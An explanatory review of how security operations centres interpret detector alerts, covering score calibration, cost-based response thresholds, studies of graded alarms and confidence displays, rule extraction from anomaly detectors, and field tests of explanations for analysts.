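The 9% is an average over all the alerts, and a score may separate those more likely to be real from the rest. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring alerts in the example include 70 of the real attacks, and the other 999 include the remaining 29. An alert in the first group is then 70% likely to be real, and one in the second group about 3%. An operator who sees only that the detector fired has to treat every alert as 9% likely to be real.

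Calculating such percentages requires a record of outcomes. If a SOC has closed 400 alerts with scores between 0.95 and 1, and 36 of them proved real, then a new alert in that range has about a 9% chance of being real. Two standard methods, both of which need examples of real attacks, estimate this chance across the whole range of scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises.

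Most SOCs have few such examples. With 400 alerts, the 9% could easily be anything from 6% to 12%. If one alert in ten thousand is linked to a true attack, as in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day will collect about 37 such alerts in a year, spread across the whole range of scores and different kinds of attack. If an operator closed a real attack by mistake, it will be missing from the record or marked as harmless.

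Berlin (2026) observes in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that malicious activity changes quickly while benign activity stays comparatively stable, so security teams keep retraining their models. Each retraining tends to change the scores, so an operator who has learned what a score of 0.97 usually means has to relearn it.

The probability that an alert with a given score is real depends on the number of attacks, even if the model doesn't change. If the network in the example has 10 malicious flows a day for a month instead of 100, the detector raises about 10 true alerts a day and the same 1,000 false ones. The chance that an alert is real falls from 9% to 1%, but the alerts look the same.

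Berlin, who works at the network company Cisco, avoids the problem by tying each score to a false positive rate instead of a probability of attack. He can measure that rate on benign data alone. A score of 0.5 means that one benign event in 1,000 scores at least that high, 0.7 means one in 10,000, and 0.95 means one in a million. After each retraining, the developer refits the conversion so that these meanings stay the same. In a network with a million flows, a threshold of 0.97 would produce less than one false alert a day on this scale, but could produce 15,000 with Gaussian scaling.

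Benign events are plentiful, but the method needs about 4/(r²p) of them, where p is the false positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 benign events, and measuring a rate of one in a million to within half its value takes 16 million. Berlin tested the method on credit card transactions, not network traffic. At a target of 0.1%, the false positive rate on new data was within 1% of the target value. At a target of 0.01%, it was about 7% off, but this result depends on only 13 transactions, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.005% and 0.016%.

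A score with a fixed false positive rate lets a SOC predict how many false alerts a threshold will produce. To work out the chance that an alert is real, the SOC must also estimate how common attacks are and what share of them the detector catches. If it cannot do that, its scores are mainly useful for deciding which alerts to examine first, and a violated rule has the advantage of showing the operator what to check.

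### When is an alert worth acting on?

Suppose an operator does have a probability, p. Acting on a false alert has a cost, C_f, and failing to act on a real one has a cost, C_m. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_f, because the action is needless only if the alert is false. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_m. Acting is cheaper when

```
(1 − p) × C_f  <  p × C_m

which rearranges to

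p  >  C_f / (C_f + C_m)
```

Say that a missed attack costs 50, a needless investigation costs 1 and needlessly isolating a machine from the network costs 10. The units don't matter, only the ratios. For an alert with a 9% chance of being real:

| Response | Worth doing above | Expected cost of responding | Expected cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 2% | 0.91 | 4.50 |
| Isolate | 17% | 9.10 | 4.50 |

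The operator should investigate this alert but not isolate the machine yet. If the investigation finds evidence that is five times as common in real attacks as in false alarms, the probability of a real attack rises from 9% to about 33%, and isolation becomes worthwhile.

The formula assumes that responding to a real attack costs nothing and prevents all the harm. In practice, an investigation takes the same time whether or not the alert is real. If the operator counts the cost of a response in both cases, the thresholds become 1/50 and 10/50, or 2% and 20%, and the decision at 9% doesn't change. Costs also vary by machine. Isolating a spare laptop might cost 1, so a 9% alert would justify it. Isolating the billing server on the last day of the month might cost 50, which would put the threshold at 50%.

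A yes-or-no rule cannot express these differences. The failed-login signature raises the same alert for 21 failures as for 2,000, and the alert's text doesn't show whether the chance of an attack is 3% or 70%. A SOC can partly make up for this by writing a second rule that fires at 200 failures, which amounts to a crude score, or by recording how often each rule's alerts prove real. If 3 of the last 150 alerts from the failed-login rule were attacks, the operator can start with a 2% estimate that a new alert is an attack. But that starting estimate is the same for every alert from the rule, while a good score can distinguish between them.

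Telling alerts apart matters most when there are too many to examine. At ten minutes each, the 1,099 daily alerts in the example would take 183 hours. That would require about 23 people working eight-hour shifts, far more than a typical SOC has. The team has to leave some alerts that pass the 2% threshold unexamined, and a score lets it start with the ones most likely to be real.

The operator on shift may be the wrong person to choose the costs. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often cannot identify the best settings for an alerting system, partly because the necessary information is hard to collect. A tier 1 operator is unlikely to know what an hour without the billing server costs, but the organisation's managers could work it out in advance.

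### Do people use graded alarms well?

The calculation assumes that people respond sensibly to probabilities. Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms have tested this with likelihood alarm displays, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988. These displays use several levels, such as "warning" and "alarm", to show how likely it is that something is wrong. In their experiment, which had just four participants, the display helped only when people were busy.

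In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test with 60 people at a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies while an automatic monitor checked containers for faults. One group saw a single kind of alarm. The other group got the same number of alerts, split into 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 much less reliable amber warnings.

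When participants had no way to check an alert, the single-alarm group acted on about two-thirds of its alerts. The two-level group acted on 99% of its alarms and 31% of its warnings, made fewer mistakes, and reported more trust in the system. When participants could check a container before deciding, both groups made equally few mistakes. However, the single-alarm group checked 92% of its alerts, while the two-level group checked only 37% of its alarms and got more of the ordering done.

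Operators in a SOC can usually check an alert against the logs, so the second result is closer to their situation and suggests that a graded alert would mainly save them time. But one click showed whether a container was faulty, while an investigation in a SOC takes several searches and may be inconclusive. Faults were also far more common among the containers, at about 30%, than attacks are among flows.

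*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (2020), a later experiment from the same laboratory, compared displays with three and four levels against two single alarms, one that fired readily and one with a higher threshold. Participants could not check the alerts. Those with the higher-threshold alarm missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did, because they acted on nearly everything it flagged. Most people with the four-level display ignored almost all of its lowest warnings, so they were in effect using a single alarm with a higher threshold. Some of the benefit of grading may therefore come from making weak alerts easy to ignore, and a SOC could get that benefit by raising the threshold of an ordinary rule. But it would then have no record of the weaker alerts, one of which might be the only trace of a real attack.

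Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found a case where graded advice made people perform worse. Eighteen graduate students looked for weapons in X-ray images of baggage, with advice from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one condition the advice was "Danger" or "Safe". In another, the software could also answer "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less certain. The extra levels made no significant difference at 70% and 80% reliability. At 90%, the students told dangerous bags from safe ones less well with the graded advice than with the two-level advice, and less well than the software did by itself. Perhaps they overruled correct advice more often when it was hedged. Each level of reliability had only six participants, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that more information doesn't always help.

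### Do people believe the right numbers?

Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed thought a confidence figure would help them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested how such figures affect people's choices. They recruited 72 people online to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use a model's. In some conditions they could see the model's prediction, and in others they had to choose without seeing it. Half also read how often the model was right on similar people, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's true success rate.

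Participants who saw the figures used the model more when its confidence was above 80% and seemed to use it slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. Those who didn't see the figures relied on it about equally at every level. The figures improved what the paper calls trust calibration, the match between how much people rely on the model and how reliable it is.

The confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Knowing that the model was unsure didn't help participants who had nothing better to go on. An operator often has something better, such as the date of the last password change. Zhang and colleagues tested for this advantage by giving some participants a fact about each person that the model lacked, but it made no significant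 difference. That fact may not have been very useful, though, because the model was almost as accurate without it.

In a second experiment, participants saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, calculated with the method behind SHAP, instead of a confidence figure. They relied on the model no more selectively than people who saw no extra information, and they were no more accurate. Only nine people saw the charts, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

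Other studies of confidence figures conflict with this one. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a study in which the displayed confidence hardly affected trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy mattered more. It also describes an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when a model's stated confidence was too high. That could happen if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. In a SOC, showing a 9% alert as 20% would push it over the threshold for isolating a machine.

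People may also give a number too much weight, even when they don't know what it means. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. Two used ordinary language, and the third only displayed its numerical estimates of how useful each possible action would be. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were or which actions they belonged to.

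Participants with and without a background in AI showed what the researchers call unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with the background rated this robot the least understandable, but they also rated it more intelligent because they associated mathematics with logical thinking. Some of them expected to be able to act on the numbers later, although they could not have learned from the numbers why the robot failed. Those without the background thought the robot was intelligent because its numbers were hard to understand.

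Participants watched videos and gave opinions, but none had to rely on a robot. The experiment is still relevant to an alert that reads "anomaly score 0.97", because that score is more like the robot's unexplained numbers than like "correct 8 times out of 10". Participants in the income experiment also learned the right answer after every case, so they could find out how reliable the figures were. Security operators often never learn whether an alert they closed was real. Some distrust numbers anyway, like the Navy operator who asked why anyone should trust a score.

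Research on SOC alerts has not yet tested the whole process from calibrated score to human decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) come closest in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They propose showing operators a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the system recommends escalating any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) probability of being an attack. They tested this with two detection models on a public collection of recorded network traffic, but simulated each operator as a fixed cut-off instead of using people.

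With the better of the two models, a cut-off of 50% missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. The proposed display, which uses a 9% cut-off, missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. Most of this improvement probably comes from the lower cut-off. Chowdhury and Tanvir did not try the 9% cut-off with uncalibrated scores, so the contribution of calibration is unknown. The uncertainty label contributed nothing, because it escalates only alerts with probabilities between 45% and 55%, and the 9% cut-off already escalates those. The data contained more than 32,000 attacks, so false alarms never outnumbered real ones as heavily as they do in a working SOC.

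The simulation also had a condition meant to represent operators who are misled by raw confidence and escalate only when it is above 70%. This raised the total cost by a third with one model but slightly lowered it with the other. We don't yet know whether real operators would follow any of these cut-offs. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners to find out, but they leave it for future work.

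## How are readable rules extracted from a model that outputs scores?

Developers can convert a SOC's anomaly detector into a set of rules that operators can read, then either show the rules beside the model's alerts or run them in place of the model. Most conversion methods treat the model as a black box, so developers only need to feed it events and record its outputs.

### Fitting a readable model to another model's outputs

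The usual method, as for any surrogate, is to record the model's outputs for many events and then fit a readable model to them. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) calls this "oracle coaching", where the oracle is the complex model. Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019) point out in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* that the readable model learns nothing from the true labels, so its rules describe the complex model rather than the data. If a detector wrongly flags every nightly backup, a good copy will contain a rule that flags them.

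The idea goes back at least to 1994, when Craven and Shavlik published *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. As the title suggests, the developer can also make up new events and query the network about them. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses this method to fit decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, and each complete path through them can be read as a rule. Every test divides the data further, so the lower branches may rest on only a few events and reflect chance. The developer can solve this by generating more events. The companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), proves that, under mild assumptions, the extracted tree converges to the one the same procedure would build without sampling error.

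Bastani and his co-authors tried their method on a model that predicted diabetes risk and on a controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart. Their trees were more accurate than those from several other methods and, in a user study, at least as easy to interpret. A physician also confirmed a causal problem that the diabetes tree had revealed.

Not every decision tree is readable. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes one that Frosst and Hinton trained on a neural network's predictions. Its branches use learned filters instead of simple thresholds, so nobody could check them by hand. Trees with simple thresholds are still used for intrusion detection. *UNAD+* (2026) fits one to a random forest, a classifier made of many trees, to give analysts an overall picture of the forest, and uses LIME to explain single decisions.

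### Why ordinary traffic is not enough

A decision tree needs examples of both outputs, "alert" and "no alert". Developers usually train anomaly detectors on ordinary traffic because they have few or no recorded attacks, so the tree has very few examples of "alert" to learn from.

Suppose a detector flags 200 of 100,000 harmless events. A decision tree that never raises an alert would agree with the detector on 99.8% of them. If the tree instead learns to pick out the 200 flagged events, it is learning to reproduce the detector's false alarms.

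In an extreme case from a 2023 paper, Li and colleagues used knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's scores, to copy a detector into a decision tree. They trained the tree on only the normal data from TON-IoT, a public collection of network traffic. The tree passed all the normal traffic in the test and caught none of the attacks. It agreed with the detector on only 7% of the test events, because the detector flagged most of them. On a working network, where nearly all traffic is harmless, the same useless tree would agree with the detector almost all the time.

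Made-up events could supply the missing examples, but choosing them is hard. Testing every combination of just two values for each of 80 features would take more than a trillion trillion queries. Random events would mostly look nothing like real traffic and would reveal little about where the detector's boundary lies.

Barbado and colleagues extracted rules from the one-class SVM, a detector that learns a boundary around the bulk of its training data. They drew a box around the events that the detector classified as normal. If the box also contained anomalous ones, they divided the normal events into smaller groups and drew a box around each, until no box contained an anomalous event. The sides of each box gave the conditions of a rule. Li and colleagues object that this method needs enough anomalous events in the training data to show when a box is too big, and that a good detector may flag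 hardly any.

### Splitting, boxing and searching

Li and colleagues also draw boxes, but they find the edges by querying the model. The model raises an alert when f(x), its output for an event x, is below a threshold φ. A low output means an unusual event, the opposite of the scoring in the 0.97 alert about the billing server.

Their first step sorts the training data into groups, because a server may handle web pages, email and a database, and one box around all three would include a lot of empty space. A tree does the sorting. At each branch it tries many possible splits, such as "packets larger than 500 bytes", and chooses the one with the highest gain:

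```
gain = I(N) − (|Nl| / |N|) × I(Nl) − (|Nr| / |N|) × I(Nr)

where I = 2p(1 − p)
```

N is the set of events at the branch, Nl and Nr are the events that go left and right, and |N| is the number of events in N. In an ordinary decision tree, p is the share of events with a particular label. Li and colleagues have no labels, so they set p to the average of the model's outputs.

For example, a branch might hold 100 events, of which 60 are nightly billing transfers with outputs of 0.95 and 40 are staff logins with outputs of 0.70. The average output is 0.85, so I is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. Separating the transfers from the logins gives an I of 0.095 for the transfers and 0.42 for the logins, so the gain is 0.255 − 0.6 × 0.095 − 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.03. A split that leaves the same mixture on both sides has a gain of 0.

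The paper argues that events of the same kind should have similar outputs, but events with similar outputs aren't necessarily of the same kind. If staff logins also had outputs of 0.95, the formula would give no reason to separate them from billing transfers, however different they were. The tree stops splitting a group when it has only one event or its outputs are nearly equal, or when the tree reaches a maximum depth. A maximum depth of 15 worked best.

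In the second step, the algorithm draws the smallest box that holds all the events in a group that the model scores as normal. If the billing transfers had between zero and two failed logins a minute and moved between 40 and 900 megabytes, those ranges set the sides of the box. But a box this tight covers only the range of values seen in training, so a minute with three failed logins falls outside it, even if the model would have scored that minute as normal.

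The third step therefore searches outward for the model's own boundary, one feature at a time. The algorithm starts with points on one side of the box, here at two failed logins. It generates new points just outside, queries the model, and keeps those with the lowest outputs. It compares the outputs of an old point and a new one to estimate the direction in which the output falls, then moves that way. It repeats this until a point's output drops below φ. If that happens at six failed logins, six becomes the new limit. If the search runs out of steps and the output has hardly changed, the algorithm sets no limit on that feature. The search needs no recorded attacks, because the model can score made-up events.

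Finally, the algorithm combines the tree's splits with the limits from the search. The rule for billing transfers might be:

```
IF    hour of day < 4
AND   failed logins per minute ≤ 6
AND   megabytes transferred ≤ 1,100
THEN  normal
```

Each group produces one rule, C1, C2 and so on. Together they form a surrogate, h, which treats an event as anomalous if it matches none of them:

```
h(x) = not (x ∈ C1)  and  not (x ∈ C2)  and  ...
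```

The minute with 34 failed logins breaks the billing rule. Each event can reach only one leaf of the tree, so no other rule can accept this one, and the surrogate raises an alert. The alert can list the conditions the event failed.

Rules of this form set fixed limits on each feature, and together the limits form a box. A model's limit on one feature can instead depend on another. For example, it might treat six failed logins as normal in a busy hour and strange in a quiet one, with the limit rising gradually as traffic grows. A box can only approximate that sloping boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may fit badly if a model's boundary is very irregular, and note that all decision trees and rules with simple thresholds share this weakness.

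### How closely the rules matched the detectors

The usual measure of success is fidelity. The 2023 paper defines it in words, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissect Black Box*, write it as a formula:

```
fidelity = (1/n) × Σ [h(xi) = f(xi)]
```

Here f(xi) is the model's decision on event i ("normal" or "anomalous"), not its raw output. The square bracket equals 1 when the surrogate and the model make the same decision and 0 when they don't, so the formula gives the share of the n events on which they agree.

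Li and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of detector. Two were the autoencoder and a related neural network, the variational autoencoder. The others were the one-class SVM and the isolation forest, which scores an event by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest. The data came from three public collections in which each row summarises one connection with 30 or 80 features. The extracted rules had these fidelities:

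| Dataset | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| TON-IoT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |

These figures are high for rules that needed no attack data. The rules also detected at least 94.6% of attacks in every test, and every attack in the TON-IoT test.

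The false alarms are more worrying. The paper's text gives the lowest true negative rate, the share of normal events that raise no alert, as 0.9715. That is correct for two of the datasets, but the results table shows 0.8268 for the variational autoencoder on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. At that rate, a network with a million harmless connections a day would produce about 173,000 false alerts. Apart from one perfect score, the best rate in the table was 0.9944, which would still mean 5,600 false alerts a day. The paper doesn't give the detectors' own true negative rates, so we can't tell how many of these false alarms came from the detectors and how many from converting them to rules.

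Li and colleagues compared their method with five others, all limited to normal data: Barbado and colleagues' boxes, Bastani and colleagues' trees, knowledge distillation, a version of LIME that combines many single explanations, and Trustee, a tree-based method designed for security. Li and colleagues' method had the highest fidelity in all 12 tests, but the margin varied a lot. The fidelity of Bastani and colleagues' trees ranged from 0.14 to 0.98, and was within three percentage points of the new method's on three tests.

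Some of the figures for the other methods look wrong. With the one-class SVM on CIC-IDS2017, the table lists perfect scores on attacks and on normal traffic for both Trustee and the new rules. Two sets of rules that label every event correctly give identical labels, so they should agree equally often with the detector. Yet the table lists a fidelity of 0.54 for Trustee and 0.93 for the new rules. For Barbado and colleagues' method, on the same detector and dataset, it lists 0.07. A year later, *Dissect Black Box*, which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, reported 0.997 for the same method, detector and dataset, higher than the 0.970 it reported for its own new method. The fidelity of the new rules may well be accurate, but the size of their lead over older methods is uncertain.

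Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *IDSForge* that even rule extractors designed for security disagree with their detectors on up to 7.17% of connections. They were promoting a rival system that uses rules directly for detection, but their figure is close to the worst result for CIC-IDS2017 in the table above.

Real training data often contain mistakes, so Li and colleagues also added noise to theirs. Three of the detectors kept a fidelity of about 0.9 or more, but the isolation forest's fell from 0.99 to 0.77 with 5% random noise and to 0.51 with 10%, at which point the rules and the detector disagreed on nearly half of all events. Adding attacks to the training data as if they were normal barely changed the fidelity, but the detector and the rules may both have learned to accept those attacks, which would also keep fidelity high.

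Removing the steps one at a time showed how much each mattered. Without the tree, fidelity fell by about one percentage point or less. Without the outward search, it fell from 0.986 to 0.965 on CIC-IDS2017 and from 0.984 to 0.065 on TON-IoT. The drop to 0.065 is hard to explain. Each final rule includes its original box, so the search can only make the rules accept more events. It could raise fidelity this much only if the boxes had wrongly rejected over 90% of the test events, but in the main test on TON-IoT the detector accepted only about 7%. Either the test data were different or one of the numbers is a mistake.

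### What the later versions changed

*Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same method to produce rules for a network switch. The switch checked traffic at 100 gigabits a second, far faster than most anomaly detectors run. On the TON-IoT dataset, each detector needed 17 to 29 rules, few enough for a person to read them all.

*Genos* also includes a way to correct the rules when operators find that a batch of alerts was false. The software groups the events that broke the same conditions, repeats the outward search from those events, and adds a new rule that accepts them. If the detector classifies that whole region as anomalous, the software exempts only a small box around the false alarms. In tests, the false positive rate fell as the software processed more corrections, while the detection of attacks stayed steady. But these corrections came from the dataset's correct labels.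 Real operators would sometimes report an attack as a false alarm, and the software would then add a rule to accept it.

*Dissect Black Box* keeps the tree but replaces the outward search with a Gaussian process. This statistical method estimates the detector's decision at points between and beyond the known ones, and how uncertain each estimate is. The rule's limits enclose the region where the estimate is normal and the uncertainty is low. On three network datasets, this produced between 13 and 23 rules for each detector, with an average of three to five conditions per rule.

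It is not clear that the change helped. On CIC-IDS2017, the new version had lower fidelity than the 2023 version for three of the four detectors (0.943 against 0.984, 0.945 against 0.962, and 0.997 against 1.000). Fidelity rose only for the one-class SVM, from 0.928 to 0.970. The comparison is rough because the two papers divided the data differently. *Dissect Black Box* doesn't include the 2023 method in its tests.

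*Ano2Rule* (2026) goes back to the outward search, and its results on the three original datasets are the same as in 2023. It adds a fourth dataset, CIC-IoT, on which fidelity ranged from 0.888 to 0.967. The paper's text says that every fidelity exceeds 0.95, but its table has several below that, including three of the four for CIC-IoT.

The more useful additions explain single alerts. *Ano2Rule* ranks the features of an event by how far each one lies outside the rule's limits. It also gives a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change that would have made the event normal. For the billing server, that might be "this minute would have been normal with five failed logins". An operator could understand this immediately, but it describes only what would have satisfied the rules, not who was trying to log in.

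### Reading the rule for a denial-of-service attack

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer with traffic until it can no longer serve its users. Li and colleagues use one to show that people can understand their rules. The attack failed three conditions, the first of which came up earlier:

| Condition for normal traffic | Observed in the attack |
|---|---|
| Mean packet size above 101.68 | 57.33 |
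| Mean time between packets above 0.063 | 0.00063 |
| Duration of the connection above 12.61 | 0.00126 |

From these numbers, an operator can work out details of the connection that a score of 0.97 would not reveal. The duration is exactly twice the mean time between packets, so there were two gaps and three packets. Their mean size is 57.33 bytes, which makes 172 bytes in total. If the times are in seconds, the whole connection lasted about a thousandth of a second.

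*Genos* explains that such attacks use small packets, send them quickly and open many short connections. All three values fit that description. But a flood is a huge number of connections, and none of the three features counts them. A monitoring tool that briefly checks whether a server is up could easily break the same conditions. So could a port scan, in which an intruder tries one entry point after another. One of the scans in *Genos* also had three packets and lasted 0.0002. The operator can see from the rule that the connection was very short and small, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether it was part of a flood.

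Li and colleagues describe the ideal process in their appendix. The system finds the rule for the event's group and lists the failed conditions, then a security expert identifies the attack and gives their own reasons. If those reasons differ greatly from the listed conditions, the detector may not be trustworthy. In the paper, Li and colleagues filled the expert's role themselves, writing the "human understanding" column with examples from labelled data.

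The equivalent table in *Dissect Black Box* shows that such explanations may depend very little on the numbers. It reuses the values 101.68 and 57.33 for a different feature, the variance in the size of packets sent in one direction. It also gives the attack a packet count of 0.00126, which is impossible. For another attack, in which an intruder secretly intercepts traffic between two parties, the explanation is that packet counts often rise and packet sizes vary a lot. But the observed values were both far below normal, with a packet count of 12 compared with more than 92 in normal traffic, and a variance of 82 compared with more than 67,000.

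Even so, readable rules exposed these problems, and they can also reveal problems with a detector. In the *Genos* scanning examples, one condition requires a port number above 1882 and another requires one of at most 1883, so together they allow only port 1883. Devices use that port to send short messages through a central server called a broker, and the normal traffic in that dataset came mainly from such brokers. A SOC that installed these rules in an office would get alerts for ordinary web browsing, which anyone who read the conditions could predict.

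Li and colleagues mention a similar danger, that a detector trained on laboratory attacks from a single machine may base its decisions on that machine's address instead of what the attacker did. An extracted rule that included the address would expose the mistake. This is probably the strongest argument for extracting rules, but it matters more to developers checking a detector before they install it than to operators handling alerts.

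### Should operators trust extracted rules as they trust signatures?

A signature and an extracted rule can look almost the same. The signature for failed logins raises an alert above 20 a minute. The person who wrote it had password guessing in mind and chose 20 for a reason, which the SOC may be able to look up or ask about. The extracted rule in the earlier example stops treating a minute as normal above six failed logins, because that is where a search found the model's output dropping below a threshold. If the developer retrained the model on next month's traffic, the limit might become four or nine.

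The alerts also mean different things. An event that matches a signature resembles a known attack, or at least what the person who wrote the signature thought an attack would look like. An event that matches no normality rule is unlike the traffic in the training data. It could be harmless, such as traffic from new accounting software, or it could be an attack that nobody has described before. The ability to catch such attacks is the main advantage of normality rules.

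Practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues said they liked rules partly because rules make it easier to trace an alert to its cause. This holds for extracted rules if the SOC runs them as its detector, since a failed condition is then the actual reason for the alert. If the original model raises the alerts and the rules only explain them, the listed conditions may not be the reason.

Participants also said that rules are easy to repair. An operator could raise the limit on failed logins from six to 40 in a few seconds, and *Genos* can make such changes automatically. But nobody knows which attacks the limit of six was catching, because the developers had no particular attack in mind. The author of a signature, by contrast, knows which attack it must still catch after an edit.

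The argument about false positives doesn't carry over well from signatures to normality rules. An author can narrow a signature to its target, but normality rules are an allowlist of acceptable activity. A SOC that lacks a signature may miss an attack, whereas one that lacks a normality rule for some legitimate activity will get a false alarm every time that activity occurs.

Authorship mattered to the manager in the FortiInsight study, but extracted rules don't preserve it. No one on a SOC's team would have written the limit of 101.68 bytes, and no one could explain why it isn't 95.

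Researchers have not yet tested whether operators notice these differences. In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote that they were working with Tencent's security department to consider practitioners' opinions, but *Ano2Rule* reports no trial with practitioners. *Dissect Black Box* lists the lack of such tests as a limitation. Researchers could show operators the same rule, telling half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an algorithm extracted it.

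A SOC could also have a senior operator review the extracted rules. With fewer than 30 rules for each detector, the operator could read them all, delete those that depend on quirks of the training data, and add their own name and a reason to the rest, such as "port 1883: the building's sensors report to the message broker". Operators on later shifts would have someone to ask about a rule, although its exact limits would still come from the model.

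## Do explanations improve operators' decisions or only their confidence?

A SOC can explain an alert by showing operators which conditions of an extracted rule the event failed, or by giving them SHAP's weights or a paragraph from a language model. Operators told Rastogi and colleagues that they want this sort of help. Testing whether it improves their decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without it, and very few researchers have done that with working operators.

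### How to test an explanation

Suppose software advises operators on 100 alerts, calling each one an attack or harmless, and is right about 80 of them. A researcher who knows the truth can count how often the operators accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. These figures are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
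| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 80 |

Explanations raised operators' accuracy from 74% to 80%, but accuracy alone is misleading here because operators also caught fewer of the software's 20 mistakes, four instead of ten. They agreed with the software more often whether it was right or wrong, and didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. Agreeing more often helps while the software is mostly right. If attackers changed their methods and the software became right only half the time, operators who behaved the same way would make the correct decision 65% of the time without explanations and about 58% with them.

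An operator who agrees with the advice hasn't necessarily relied on it, because they may have reached the same verdict independently. Researchers can account for this by asking operators for a judgement before showing the advice and counting how often they change that judgement, or by including a group that gets no advice.

A trust questionnaire can't replace these counts. It typically measures whether people find a system reliable, predictable and believable. The operators in the right-hand column agree with the software more, so they would probably rate it higher than those on the left, even though they caught fewer mistakes. Whether the extra trust is good depends on how often the software is right, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

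### Explanations for working operators

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, came close to comparing a rule with a score. They interviewed ten people with direct or supporting roles in a SOC and showed them two similar alerts. One came from a signature that detects a network scan by looking for 50 connection requests from one address within a second. The other came from a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 and treats anything above 0.5 as malicious. The interviewees considered the neural network's alert without an explanation and with LIME and SHAP explanations, each a table of the three most important features. They also got a summary of the training data and a short guide to interpreting the tables.

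The operators found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, which didn't surprise the researchers, since most of the operators were used to such alerts. The explained alert gave them a broader view of the data, but they didn't think it explained enough to base a decision on, and they couldn't see how to influence the model's future predictions. They didn't think either alert would be faster to analyse than the other. One interviewee was more enthusiastic and said that LIME and SHAP showed features "I never would have thought of checking", and that this would speed up the work.

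Those features may not have been worth the attention. One of the three in the SHAP table was a "time to live" of 254. Computers commonly start this number at 64, 128 or 255, and each router on the way lowers it by one, so 254 suggests that the packets crossed a single router. That may reflect the layout of the laboratory network where the training data was recorded more than it reflects scanning. Eriksson and Grov collected opinions rather than decisions, so their study can't show whether the new features would have helped or misled anyone.

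The interviewees also wanted to know more about how the model worked as a whole. This surprised the researchers, who had expected to hide such details from operators. When Suh, Alperin and colleagues tried to add explanations to a tool for security analysts (*More Questions than Answers?*, 2024), however, people with little background in AI had trouble interpreting LIME and SHAP, and the analysts needed something simpler that interrupted their work less. Most of Eriksson and Grov's interviewees had a master's degree, and they had time to discuss two alerts at length.

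*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested explanations on live alerts with a team of eleven analysts. The analysts already used a model that classified files such as PDFs as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used a version of SHAP to rank the ten features that most influenced each classification. Red bars pointed towards "malicious" and green bars towards "benign". The researchers logged the analysts' clicks for 36 days before introducing the tool and 43 days afterwards.

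In that time the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened an older explanation in two of the nine events before the change, and the new one in two of the eight after it. The abstract says the tool did not improve the accuracy of the analysts' decisions, but the tables show only whether the analysts agreed with the model, not whether either was right. They agreed in 15 of the 16 events where the model gave a definite answer, and the remaining one was still under investigation. The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, which would include any attack that an analyst wrongly dismissed.

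So the deployment shows little about the effect of reading an explanation, but it does show that busy analysts may not read one. This was partly because the explanations were in a different program from the one where analysts recorded their decisions, and some analysts had missed the only day of training. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that their starting premise was false. The model was one of several detectors, which often contradicted each other, and the analysts could look at the suspicious file itself. Working out why one detector had classified the file as it did was not necessarily the quickest way to decide about it.

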